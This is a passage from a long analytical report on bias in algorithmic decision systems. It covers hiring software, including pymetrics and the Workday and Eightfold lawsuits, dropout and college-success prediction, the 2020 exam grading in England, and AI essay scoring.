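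Across all jobs, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. But 10.6% of individual positions had an impact ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a statistically significant gap. These positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. Pooling the data hid these gaps, just as a vendor that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could have equal overall rates for men and women. New York City's bias-audit rules allow vendors to pool data from several employers, so an audit under those rules could miss such gaps.

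The same people also tended to be rejected repeatedly. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all four. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if each decision were independent and every position equally selective, about 3% of these applicants would have been rejected all four times. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected every time. Bommasani and colleagues also calculated the expected rate of repeated rejection from each position's own selectivity, and the actual rate was significantly higher.

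Independent employers would also tend to reject the same weak applicants, so agreement between models does not prove that they are wrong. For comparison, the researchers used an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Repeated rejections in that experiment were no more common than chance would predict. But its résumés were made equally appealing, so the companies had little difference in quality to agree about. A better comparison would follow the same real applicants through several unrelated screening systems.

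*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether more people go without work when companies share hiring software. If each company hires the highest-ranked candidate still available, as many people find jobs as under separate rankings, though not necessarily the same people. Separate algorithms can also exclude a group if each is biased against it. But the argument about the number of jobs filled assumes that companies keep hiring down a shared ranking, whereas a pymetrics applicant who scored below a job's threshold was unlikely to be considered at all.

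Applying more widely reduces the risk of being rejected everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues applied 495 pymetrics models to 939 applicants, and every applicant passed at least 52 of them. But people do not apply for every kind of job. When the researchers limited the simulation to jobs that shared applicants with the ones each person had actually sought, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

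## The discrimination lawsuit against Workday

Workday is a California company whose software collects and screens job applications for more than 11,500 organisations. In February 2023 Derek Mobley, a job seeker, sued the company, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* describes *Mobley v. Workday* as one of the first cases to challenge the use of AI in hiring. No court has found the software biased. So far the judges have decided who can sue, under which laws, and what evidence Workday must hand over.

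### Mobley's applications

Mobley's allegations appear in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). He is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. His résumé lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, so it indirectly reveals his race, sex and approximate age. From 2017 he applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that used Workday, and all of them rejected him. One job was at Hewlett Packard, where he was already doing similar work as a contractor. Unum rejected him for another at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

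A rejection at that hour suggests that a computer made the decision, but it doesn't show that the computer discriminated. For example, the employer might have set the software to reject anyone who lacked a particular qualification.

### What the software does

The lawsuit now concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from a job advert and an application, compares them, and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Spotlight also measures how well an application fits a job, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters. Workday acquired Spotlight and Fetch when it bought HiredScore in 2024.

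The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on data about employers' existing workforces, which Workday disputes (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Such training would resemble the pymetrics method, which can penalise a group that is scarce among current staff even if managers hired fairly. If Candidate Skills Match only compares lists of skills, it could still disadvantage older applicants, perhaps because they describe their skills in dated terms, but the make-up of an employer's workforce would not be the cause. Outsiders can't tell whether imbalanced data plays any part without knowing how Workday trained each feature.

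Workday told HR Dive (2026) that its recruiting tools "are not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics". That does not rule out the use of proxies, such as graduation year for age. The company also says its customers decide whom to reject.

### The vendor as the employers' agent

The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the amended complaint's disparate-impact claims to proceed. Federal discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software vendor is neither. Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that it finds workers for employers. But the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent, and Lin found that Mobley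 had plausibly alleged that employers delegated part of their hiring to Workday by letting its software reject some applicants and recommend others.

Lin contrasted this with an employer that sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker would not be liable, because its program plays no part in deciding whom to reject. She also described a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs a tool to reject every graduate of historically Black colleges. The employers would not know, so they could not be liable for intentional discrimination. Unless the law covered the vendor, apparently nobody would be liable.

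Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. To claim disparate impact, Mobley had to allege a significant disparity, a specific practice, and a causal link between the two. Lin found that his many rejections, their timing and the allegations about biased training data were enough at that stage. She likened his rejections to a single employer turning down more than 100 qualified applicants like him.

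Still, 100 rejections of one man are weaker statistical evidence than rejections of 100 different people, because any flaw in his résumé could count against him every time. Citing a Workday witness, the plaintiffs say there were 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If each application independently had a 7.6% chance of an offer, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time. If the chance were 2%, about 13% of them would be.

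### The age-discrimination collective

On 16 May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people must opt into. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". A person qualifies only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application without recommending them, and the software then either passed that result to the employer or rejected them automatically. Lin left the parties to work out which ratings counted as a recommendation.

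At this stage the plaintiffs needed little more than plausible allegations, and the main consequence was that potential members would receive notice of the lawsuit. Workday objected that employers can switch off its AI features, that applicants differ in their qualifications, and that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period. Lin replied that the members shared the central question of whether the AI disadvantaged people over 40. Members did not have to show that they would have got a job, because the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms. Their qualifications could still affect any claim for compensation.

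The court later added applicants screened by the HiredScore features. The deadline for joining was 7 March 2026, according to Wiggins Childs' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers.

### Whether the age law protects applicants

In January 2026, Workday argued that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts had reached that conclusion in other cases. Workday also pointed out that Congress had considered amending the law to cover applicants but had not done so.

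Lin rejected the argument on 6 March. HR Dive reports that she gave little weight to the failed amendments because the Supreme Court had rejected similar reasoning. She was also persuaded by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, which has long held that applicants are covered. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Heather Bussing considers Workday's arguments weak and suspects that the company's strategy is to fight everything and delay. But the two appeals courts' rulings show that the question is open to serious dispute. In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A higher court could still overturn her ruling later and end the federal age claim.

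### Health and California law

The March ruling also dismissed a disability claim by Jill Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma, because the complaint did not explain how the software disadvantaged people with physical disabilities. The plaintiffs then alleged that the software could infer poor health from proxies such as medical leave or gaps in employment. On 22 June 2026 Lin let the amended claim proceed. However, Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains that Workday had argued only that Hughes lacked permission to add the new allegations, not that they were insufficient. The ruling is therefore little evidence of their strength.

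The same ruling allowed claims under California's discrimination law, even though some plaintiffs live outside California. The plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designs and runs the software from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin also rejected Workday's argument that its liability should depend on its customers' liability. Under California law, an employer's agent can be directly liable for what it does on the employer's behalf.

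### The motion to break up the collective

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes, which would cover eligible applicants without each having to sign up. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those people. It adds that two companies built the three features using different data, and that each customer configures them, so a court would have to examine the AI's role job by job.

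Lin is due to hear both motions, including the one on class certification, on 9 March 2027. This time she will look at the evidence more closely. If she breaks up the collective, its members will have to pursue their age claims individually.

### What the statistics would need to show

To prove disparate impact, the plaintiffs need to compare how the software treated different groups and show that it caused the difference. Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications from people under 40 and 1,000 from older people in both the year before and the year after it switches on Candidate Skills Match.

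| | Under 40 | 40 and over | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewed, software off | 100 | 90 | 0.90 |
| Interviewed, software on | 100 | 65 | 0.65 |
| Rated "strong" or "good" | 300 | 210 | 0.70 |

The ratings show a gap of nine percentage points, which would be very unlikely to arise by chance in groups this large. If each group had only 20 people, a result of six in one group and four in the other would have a slightly lower impact ratio but could easily arise by chance.

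The interviews help to show causation. Older applicants did slightly worse even without the software, but the gap widened once the employer switched it on. If the impact ratio had been 0.65 in both years, the software would be a less likely cause than the recruiters or the mix of applicants. The gap could also have widened for another reason, such as a change in the jobs on offer, so the plaintiffs would need to find the same pattern at many employers. They would also need to compare applicants with similar skills, in case the older ones met fewer of the job requirements.

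Workday says that people in the lawsuit reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the software made no difference, because most job applications fail anyway and people who join a lawsuit over rejections are not a typical sample of applicants.

Each feature needs separate analysis too, since pooling can hide bias, as it did in the pymetrics study.

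### Why applicants cannot get the evidence themselves

A rejected applicant doesn't know what rating the software gave, whether the employer had switched it on, or how other applicants fared. Researchers can test a language model by sending it thousands of résumés with different names, but they can't query Workday's tools this way. They could send fictitious applications to employers, but the replies would reflect both the software's effect and the recruiters' decisions.

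The plaintiffs therefore depend on discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence from the other and from third parties. In January 2026 the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), criticised their lawyers for sending no subpoenas to employers, although Workday had given them a customer list three months earlier.

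In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday did not have to produce its customers' applicant data. Workday's contracts make the customers the owners of that data, so the court found that Workday did not control it (CDF Labor Law, 2026). But some employers that received subpoenas had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

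Beeler also let Workday withhold its own bias tests. The company's lawyers had selected the data, and the tests were meant to help them give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected the data, code and results. The plaintiffs argued that Workday had given up this protection by advertising its bias testing in a public fact sheet. Beeler disagreed, and Lin upheld the ruling in June. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter for defence lawyers, warns that a company risks losing the privilege if it cites favourable results in court. Otherwise, a vendor that tests its software this way can tell customers that it checks for bias while keeping the findings secret.

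Beeler ordered Workday to hand over the workforce reports it files with the government, because the company uses the same AI tools in its own hiring. But such reports count a company's employees, and the plaintiffs need information about the applicants the software rejected.

Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data from discovery does not include it, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. Graduation year could serve as a proxy for age, as Lin suggested when discussing how to notify members of the collective, but people who graduated late would end up in the wrong group, which would make any gap look smaller. In the example above, misclassifying a tenth of each age group would shrink the difference in good ratings from 90 people to 72.

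The plaintiffs are also unlikely to get much help from the EEOC. It supported Mobley in 2024, but in September 2025 it told its staff to close their disparate-impact investigations.

### The lawsuit against Eightfold

The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in January 2026, do not need to compare groups because they are challenging the secrecy of the screening. They allege that Eightfold AI, another hiring-software company, compiled reports on applicants without their knowledge or consent. According to HR Dive, they also allege that the company used unverified third-party information and ranked people by their "likelihood of success".

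The claim relies on consumer-reporting law, which Congress wrote with credit bureaus and background checks in mind. Where the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act applies, an employer must get an applicant's permission before obtaining a report and provide a copy before rejecting them because of it. The applicant can then dispute errors. The plaintiffs must show that Eightfold's rankings count as consumer reports, but they don't have to prove that the rankings favour any group.

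If they win, applicants could find out what the software recorded about them and correct it. But one person's report would not show whether the software rates older or Black applicants lower in general. Someone would still have to collect reports from many people, along with their age and race, to find that out.

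## Predicting which students will fail

Many schools and colleges use early warning systems, which predict which students will drop out or fail so that staff can help them. By 2015 more than half of US public schools had one. Flagged students are supposed to get tutoring or counselling, so even a false alarm might help a student. Wisconsin's system is among the best documented because the state gave researchers both its predictions and the students' later outcomes, while the job applicants suing Workday have not been able to get comparable data.

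### Red, yellow and green labels in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) gave students in the middle grades a score from 0 to 100 for their chance of graduating from high school on time. A score of 60 meant that 60% of similar students in earlier years had graduated on time, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*. DEWS calculated the score from the previous year's attendance, suspensions, changes of school and test results, and from the student's school and demographic details. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, count more than 40 features, including race, sex, family income and the share of non-white students in the year group.

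The label was whether a student graduated on time. Because that takes years to find out, the model that scored eighth graders in 2020–21 was trained on data from students who were in eighth grade between 2011 and 2016.

The state set its threshold at 78.5 and gave each score a margin of error, usually about three points. It labeled students high risk if the whole range fell below 78.5, moderate risk if the range included 78.5, and low risk otherwise. A score of 74 typically meant high risk, 77 moderate and 83 low. Each year the state labeled about 11% of students high risk and 6% moderate risk.

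The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023) reports that schools received a list of students twice a year, each labelled red, yellow or green. Counsellors mainly used it to decide which new ninth graders to look at first. The state recommended starting with the red labels but did not require it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what schools did with them.

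### False alarms by race

In April 2023 The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, reported on the state's internal equity analysis from 2021. The false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students, and 18 points higher for Hispanic students.

The Markup also states that the predictions were wrong nearly three-quarters of the time. This appears to describe only the red and yellow labels. Perdomo and colleagues found that just under 70% of students with a red label graduated on time, compared with 83% of those with a yellow label and nearly 97% of those with a green one. For red and yellow combined, the figure is about 75%. But a red label meant that a student's estimated chance of graduating was below 78.5%, not that the student would probably fail to graduate. Students with red labels were about ten times as likely as those with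 green labels not to graduate on time.

However, the scores were too pessimistic, and more so for white students. White students who scored about 35 had an 80% graduation rate, as did non-white students who scored about 60. A counsellor who started with the lowest scores would therefore reach the white students first, although both groups were equally at risk. Perdomo and colleagues found this pattern at every level of risk. They also found that students with disabilities and students from low-income families ranked behind other students with the same risk.

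This finding is compatible with the state's analysis if the 42-point gap is a difference in false positive rates, meaning the share of eventual graduates who had received a warning. A group with more students at risk tends to have a higher false positive rate even when the scores are well calibrated, and in 2019–20, 75% of Black students graduated on time, compared with 94% of white students. Black students who graduated could therefore have been more likely than white graduates to have received a warning, even though the scores understated Black students' risk relative to white students'.

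The state withdrew the scores in October 2023. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction (2023) told school districts in a letter that it wanted to explore tools that met the current needs of staff and students. The on-time graduation rate reached a record 92% in 2024–25, according to the department's *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal*. Most of that year's graduates were in eighth grade in 2020–21, when DEWS was still running, so the record rate does not show that schools can do without such scores.

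### Whether a red label changed graduation

Students with red labels already differed from other students before getting them, so comparing graduation rates does not show whether the label helped. Perdomo and colleagues instead used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a threshold. A student whose range ended at 78.4 got a red label and one whose range ended at 78.6 got a yellow one, although their prospects were almost identical. If red labels brought useful help, the graduation rate should be higher just below the threshold than just above it.

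The researchers compared 1,888 students within a point of the threshold, in districts that used the system. Attendance, race and family income were similar on both sides. They estimated that a red label instead of a yellow one raised the chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). For a yellow label instead of a green one, the estimate was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

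An effect of five points would be large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th, but the true effect could also be zero. The test provides little evidence about students far below the threshold, who were most at risk. It also compares two kinds of warning rather than a warning with no warning.

Randomised trials of other early warning systems have also been disappointing. Perdomo and colleagues describe a trial in 73 Midwestern schools with about 38,000 students. After a year, the schools with a warning system had slightly less chronic absence, but the system had no effect on suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

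### Why school-level information did nearly as well

Perdomo and colleagues also questioned whether schools needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the available features and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores, spending and local incomes. They tested both on about 40,000 students and looked at the 11% each model rated most at risk. In the full model's group, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% in the school-level model's group.

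The results were close because Wisconsin's school districts are highly segregated by race and income, and students at the same school tend to have similar prospects. The state has more than 500 high schools, and five of them account for 10% of its dropouts. More than two-thirds of the students at those five schools are Black or Hispanic, and over 90% qualify for free or reduced-price lunches.

Perdomo and colleagues argue that the remaining difference does not matter for deciding whom to help. If tutoring raised any struggling student's chance of graduating by five percentage points, giving it to 4,400 students, or 11% of the test group, would produce 220 more graduates whichever model chose the students.

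This depends on tutoring working equally well for both sets of students. The full model's 4,400 students include about 300 more who will not graduate on time, and they have lower test scores and attendance. The full model is better if tutoring helps the students furthest behind the most. But the researchers consider it plausible that tutoring helps those close to graduating the most, in which case the school-level model is better.

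The school-level model also misses struggling students at successful schools. About 10% of the test group were not on the school-level list, even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. But some remedies, such as smaller classes, can only be applied to whole schools. Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying their conclusion to places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

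### Predicting who will finish college

In *Inside the Black Box*, Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2023) tested whether models that predict college success make different mistakes for different racial groups. They used a nationally representative survey of 15,244 Americans who were in tenth grade in 2002, and kept only those who went to a four-year college. The models predicted whether a student would earn a bachelor's degree within eight years of their expected high school graduation, using 27 features that included grades, family background and facts about the high school.

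The researchers trained four common types of model (decision trees, random forests, logistic regression and support vector machines) on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. They repeated this with 30 random splits. Average accuracy was 77%, with no significant difference between the types. The table gives the error rates for random forests. The last column can be calculated from the other three.

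| Group | Earned a degree | Wrongly predicted to fail, among those who earned a degree | Wrongly predicted to succeed, among those who did not | Earned a degree, among those predicted to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 73% | 6% | 73% | 37% |
| White | 72% | 12% | 65% | 47% |
| Hispanic | 63% | 21% | 28% | 34% |
| Black | 56% | 19% | 33% | 26% |

Gándara and colleagues conclude that the models are less accurate for Black and Hispanic students, which is true of students who earned a degree but not of students overall. The rates in the table imply an overall accuracy of about 75% for Black students, 76% for Hispanic students and 73% for white students. The models more often wrongly predicted failure for Black and Hispanic students who earned a degree, and more often wrongly predicted success for white and Asian students who did not. Their predictions of failure were still correct more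 often for Black students than for white students.

The consequences depend on how a college uses the predictions. If it rejects applicants predicted to fail, capable Black and Hispanic applicants lose more places. If it offers tutoring to students predicted to fail, the models miss 65% of the white students and 33% of the Black students who need it.

### How far standard corrections helped

Gándara and colleagues tried four corrections, and none eliminated the gaps. The simplest, reweighting, makes some training examples count more so that every group appears equally successful. If 70% of all students earn a degree but only 56% of one group do, each graduate in that group counts as 1.25 students and each non-graduate as 0.68. Reweighting barely reduced the gaps for random forests but worked better for logistic regression and support vector machines.

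Another method altered the other features to make them less useful as proxies for race, and this helped Black students most. The most effective correction built a fairness requirement into training, which narrowed the gaps in both kinds of error and in the share of students predicted to succeed. These three methods reduced accuracy by only one or two percentage points.

The fourth method trained a second model to correct the first. This reduced the gaps in error rates but not the gap in predicted success, and raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points. The gain is surprisingly large for a method meant to make predictions fairer, and other researchers would need to reproduce it before a college relied on the method.

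### Which imbalance was at work

Because reweighting did so little, Gándara and colleagues conclude that a shortage of successful students from disadvantaged groups in the training data "is not a key source of bias". But reweighting only changes the balance of successes and failures within each group. In the example above, 100 students still count as 100 after reweighting, so it does not test whether the data contains too few Black students overall. The gaps for smaller groups varied more between random splits, which suggests that small numbers made the results less stable.

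In Wisconsin, a shortage of Black students in the training data is an unlikely cause. The state has about 65,000 students in each grade, 9% of them Black, so five years of data would include roughly 29,000 Black students. Label bias is also unlikely, since schools record graduation directly. But the base rates differ widely, and the success of the school-level model suggests that much of the difference comes from where students live and study.

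DEWS recorded some of these circumstances as traits of the student. One feature was days suspended, which depends on the school's discipline policy as well as the student's behaviour. If students at two schools get into the same kind of fight but only one school suspends for it, the suspended student will appear to be at greater risk. The prediction may still be accurate, because a suspension can make graduation less likely. But the prediction could lead staff to try to change the student when the school's policy is part of the problem.

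The features may also be less informative about some groups. *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?* (Bird, Castleman and Song, 2023) found that community colleges' existing records predicted Black students' success less well than white students', especially for new students. More records of the same kind would not help much, but new kinds of information might.

Studies of other systems also cast doubt on simple fixes. The review *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes an audit of three models that update a student's predicted dropout risk during an online session. Neither oversampling minority groups nor building separate models reduced the bias, and for some groups they could make it worse. Gándara and colleagues cite a study in which racial gaps in dropout predictions largely persisted whether or not the model had access to attributes such as race.

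### When a false alarm brings support

Gándara and colleagues suggest that a model that wrongly predicts failure for Black and Hispanic students may bring them more resources if its warnings lead to help. But they warn that staff may come to think of these students as less capable.

Extra warnings are less useful when support is scarce. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of warning systems that colleges buy from vendors, gives the hypothetical example of an adviser with a list of 40 students to contact. One is a first-generation student whom the software flagged largely because of her postcode and funding. She is doing well, so contacting her takes time that another student needs, and it may make her feel that the college doubts she belongs there. An international student who is struggling in his third language is not on the list. Adjusting the scores for fairness can change which students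 are listed, but it does not give the adviser more time.

A group can also receive many false alarms and still get less help than it needs. In Wisconsin, non-white students ranked behind white students who were equally at risk. In the 2025 version of their study, Bird and colleagues found that using either of their two models to allocate support would result in fewer Black students near the cut-off receiving it.

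The evidence that warnings lower teachers' expectations is mostly indirect. Gándara and colleagues cite research by Seth Gershenson and Nicholas Papageorge on how teachers' racial bias holds back students' attainment, but that research concerns teachers' own expectations rather than their reactions to software. Two Black students in Wisconsin, Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, wrote in The Markup that they were shocked to learn that the state used race to predict graduation. Newton called the "high risk" label unmotivating. Neither student had known about DEWS until a reporter contacted them, so any earlier effect on them would have come through school staff.

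Townsend also recalled that a counsellor would not recommend her for advanced classes after a year of uneven grades. She took two anyway, with encouragement from Newton and her parents, and enjoyed them. She did not link the counsellor's advice to DEWS, but a DEWS warning could similarly discourage another student from taking advanced classes. Perdomo and colleagues' test would not detect this harm if the student still graduated on time.

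Their test does measure the combined effect of help and stigma on graduation. For students near the threshold, a red label probably did not lower the graduation rate by more than about two percentage points compared with a yellow one. For non-white students alone, the estimated effect was a gain of 1.8 points, but the data were also consistent with a loss of up to seven points.

A warning can help a student only if staff act on it. Schools using Montana's system, which leaves out race and family income, varied widely in whether they did. Clausen, Stoddard and Hill (2026) found in *Montana Early Warning System for Dropout Prevention* that students with a score were three percentage points more likely to graduate than comparable students without one. The schools chose whether to use the system and sometimes which students to score, so the difference may have other causes. In a small survey,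 39% of the schools using the system said they used no data to intervene with students. In those schools, a false alarm could affect how staff saw a student without bringing any help.

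## Automated grading and detection of AI-written essays

Software that sets a grade or flags a student for cheating can do direct harm when it is wrong, whereas a dropout warning only suggests whom a school should help. In the best-known case, Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used a statistical formula rather than machine learning to set exam grades in 2020.

### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of Covid-19. Ofqual needed another way to award GCSEs, which students take at about 16, and A levels, which universities use to select applicants. It asked teachers for the grade each student would probably have achieved and for a ranking of the students in each subject.

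The teachers' grades were generous. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), they would have raised the share of A-level grades that were A*, the top grade, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. The share at B or above would have gone from 51.1% to 65%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted how students would do on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others, so Ofqual wanted to hold them all to one standard. Its formula had three steps:

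1. For each subject at each school, it took the spread of grades from recent years.
2. It adjusted that spread if this year's students had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors.
3. It gave out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

Suppose a school has 20 chemistry students whose earlier exam results match those of previous years.

| Grade | Share in past years | Grades available this year | Grades the teachers proposed |
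|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 5% | 1 | 1 |
| A | 15% | 3 | 5 |
| B | 30% | 6 | 7 |
| C | 30% | 6 | 5 |
| D | 20% | 4 | 2 |

The student ranked fifth gets a B, although the teachers proposed an A. In total, seven of the 20 students get a lower grade than their teachers proposed. In a class this large, only the teachers' ranking counts, not the grades they proposed. An outstanding student at a school with no recent A* could get one only if the adjustment in the second step made one available.

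The method is unreliable for a school that enters three students a year, because one brilliant or struggling student can change the whole grade distribution. Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' grades where a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, based on current and past entries, and used those grades unchanged for the smallest groups. Because teachers' grades were generous, students in small classes benefited. Private schools have more small classes, and their share of A-level grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2.0 points at state comprehensives.

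The formula lowered about 39% of A-level grades in England, mostly by one grade, and raised about 2%. Ofqual stressed that 96.4% of the final grades were within one grade of the teachers', but a student can lose a university place by dropping one grade.

Ofqual also compared results across demographic groups and found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. But a formula that reproduces each school's past results tends to preserve existing gaps between groups. A check for new gaps would not reveal the unfairness to a strong student at a school with weak past results. In Wisconsin, too, school-level information predicted graduation fairly well overall but missed students who differed from their schoolmates.

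Results came out on 13 August, and students protested. The decision to award the teachers' grades instead came on 17 August, according to a notice on Ofqual's withdrawn *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020). Students kept their calculated grade if it was higher, as Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) explains. The reversal helped everyone the formula had marked down, but it also brought back the differences between cautious and generous teachers and any bias in how teachers rated particular groups.

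### Essay scores by ethnicity

Developers build essay-scoring software either by training a model on essays that people have already marked or by giving a general language model the marking guide and asking it for a score. To look for bias, researchers compare the software's scores with those of human raters. Many use PERSUADE 2.0, a public collection of about 26,000 argumentative essays by US school students, marked from 1 to 6.

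In 2024 Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a US testing organisation, had OpenAI's GPT-4o mark 13,121 of these essays. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, described their unpublished draft. GPT-4o gave an average score of 2.8, compared with 3.7 from human raters. Asian American students had the largest drop, from 4.3 with human raters to 3.2 with GPT-4o, while white, Black and Hispanic students each dropped about 0.9 points. The drop for Asian American students was larger by about a fifth to a quarter of a point, though they still had the highest average.

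Johnson and Zhang do not know the cause. GPT-4o rarely gave top marks, awarding three 6s where the human raters awarded 732, and this could have lowered Asian American students' scores the most because they wrote the strongest essays. But if the only cause were that GPT-4o deducted more from better essays, Black students should have lost less than white students, whose human scores are generally higher in this collection. Comparing essays with the same human score would help identify the cause.

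Other scorers have favoured Asian students. The Hechinger Report cites a 2012 study in which an older ETS system gave inflated marks to test-takers from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong. Some of them may have memorised well-structured but off-topic paragraphs, which human raters easily noticed. *Augmenting AI Scoring of Essays with GPT-Generated Responses* (Zhang, Badola and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate scorer for each of seven essay topics. The scorers tended to give Asian and Pacific Islander students higher marks than human raters did. Each was trained on fewer than 90 essays by these students, and adding GPT-written essays to the training data reduced the excess on all seven topics.

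A second ETS study gives reason to doubt that this fixes underrepresentation. Badola, Zhang and Li (2026), in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*, trained one scorer on 10,875 essays, 47% of them by white students. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the scorer's agreement with human raters was 0.836 for white students and between 0.806 and 0.811 for the other groups. The researchers attribute the difference to the large share of white students in the data. But agreement was almost the same for Hispanic students, who wrote 28% of the training essays, as for Asian students, who wrote 4%.

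This scorer rated essays from every group roughly 0.15 to 0.2 points too high. Badola and colleagues asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o to imitate essays by students from each group, then added the imitations of non-white students' essays to the training data. The overscoring shrank for every group, including white students, even though no imitations of their essays were added. It also shrank whether or not the GPT model had correctly guessed the race of the students it was imitating. The improvement may have come from extra examples of very good and very bad essays, which are scarce in the original data, rather than from better representation of any group.

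General language models are not necessarily more biased than trained scorers. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) found that error rates differed between groups for both GPT-4o mini and a scorer trained on student essays, but the differences were mostly smaller for GPT-4o mini.

### Essay scores by first language

A writer's first language affects grammar, word choice and the structure of an argument, so software may respond to it even with no record of who the writer is. In an early study, Yancey, LaFlair and colleagues (2023) found no significant bias by gender or first language when GPT-4 marked short essays.

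In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o score 5,592 essays from the PERSUADE corpus and, in separate sessions, guess whether each writer was a native English speaker. Among writers it classified correctly, its average scoring error was 0.21 points larger for non-native than for native speakers; among the rest, it was 0.04 points smaller. Differences between male and female students were minimal.

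Essays that are easy to recognise as non-native probably contain more unusual English, which may make them harder to score, so the result does not prove that recognising a non-native writer causes the error. GPT-4o also identified whether a writer was a native speaker correctly only about 82% of the time. Because 90% of the writers were native speakers, answering "native" every time would have been more accurate.

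*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) is the largest recent test. Gayed trained Gemma 3, an open model from Google, further on 480 marked essays, then used it to score 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The sample had 1,100 essays from each of 11 first languages. The exam's human scores are public only as low, medium and high bands. Within the same band, the model gave speakers of German, French, Spanish and Italian higher scores on average than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. On the model's five-point scale, the two sets of speakers were 0.21 points apart on average among low-band essays, and about a third of a point apart among medium-band and high-band ones.

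The table's last column shows how far each group's scores were from the average for their band, in standard deviations.

| First language | Essays in the training data | Rated high by humans | Of those, also rated high by the model | Distance from band average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 26 | 61.2% | 85.6% | +0.55 |
| French | 23 | 41.8% | 79.3% | +0.32 |
| Spanish | 52 | 41.6% | 75.1% | +0.11 |
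| Italian | 5 | 28.5% | 70.6% | −0.01 |
| Chinese | 83 | 25.0% | 57.5% | −0.23 |
| Korean | 56 | 23.0% | 57.7% | −0.34 |
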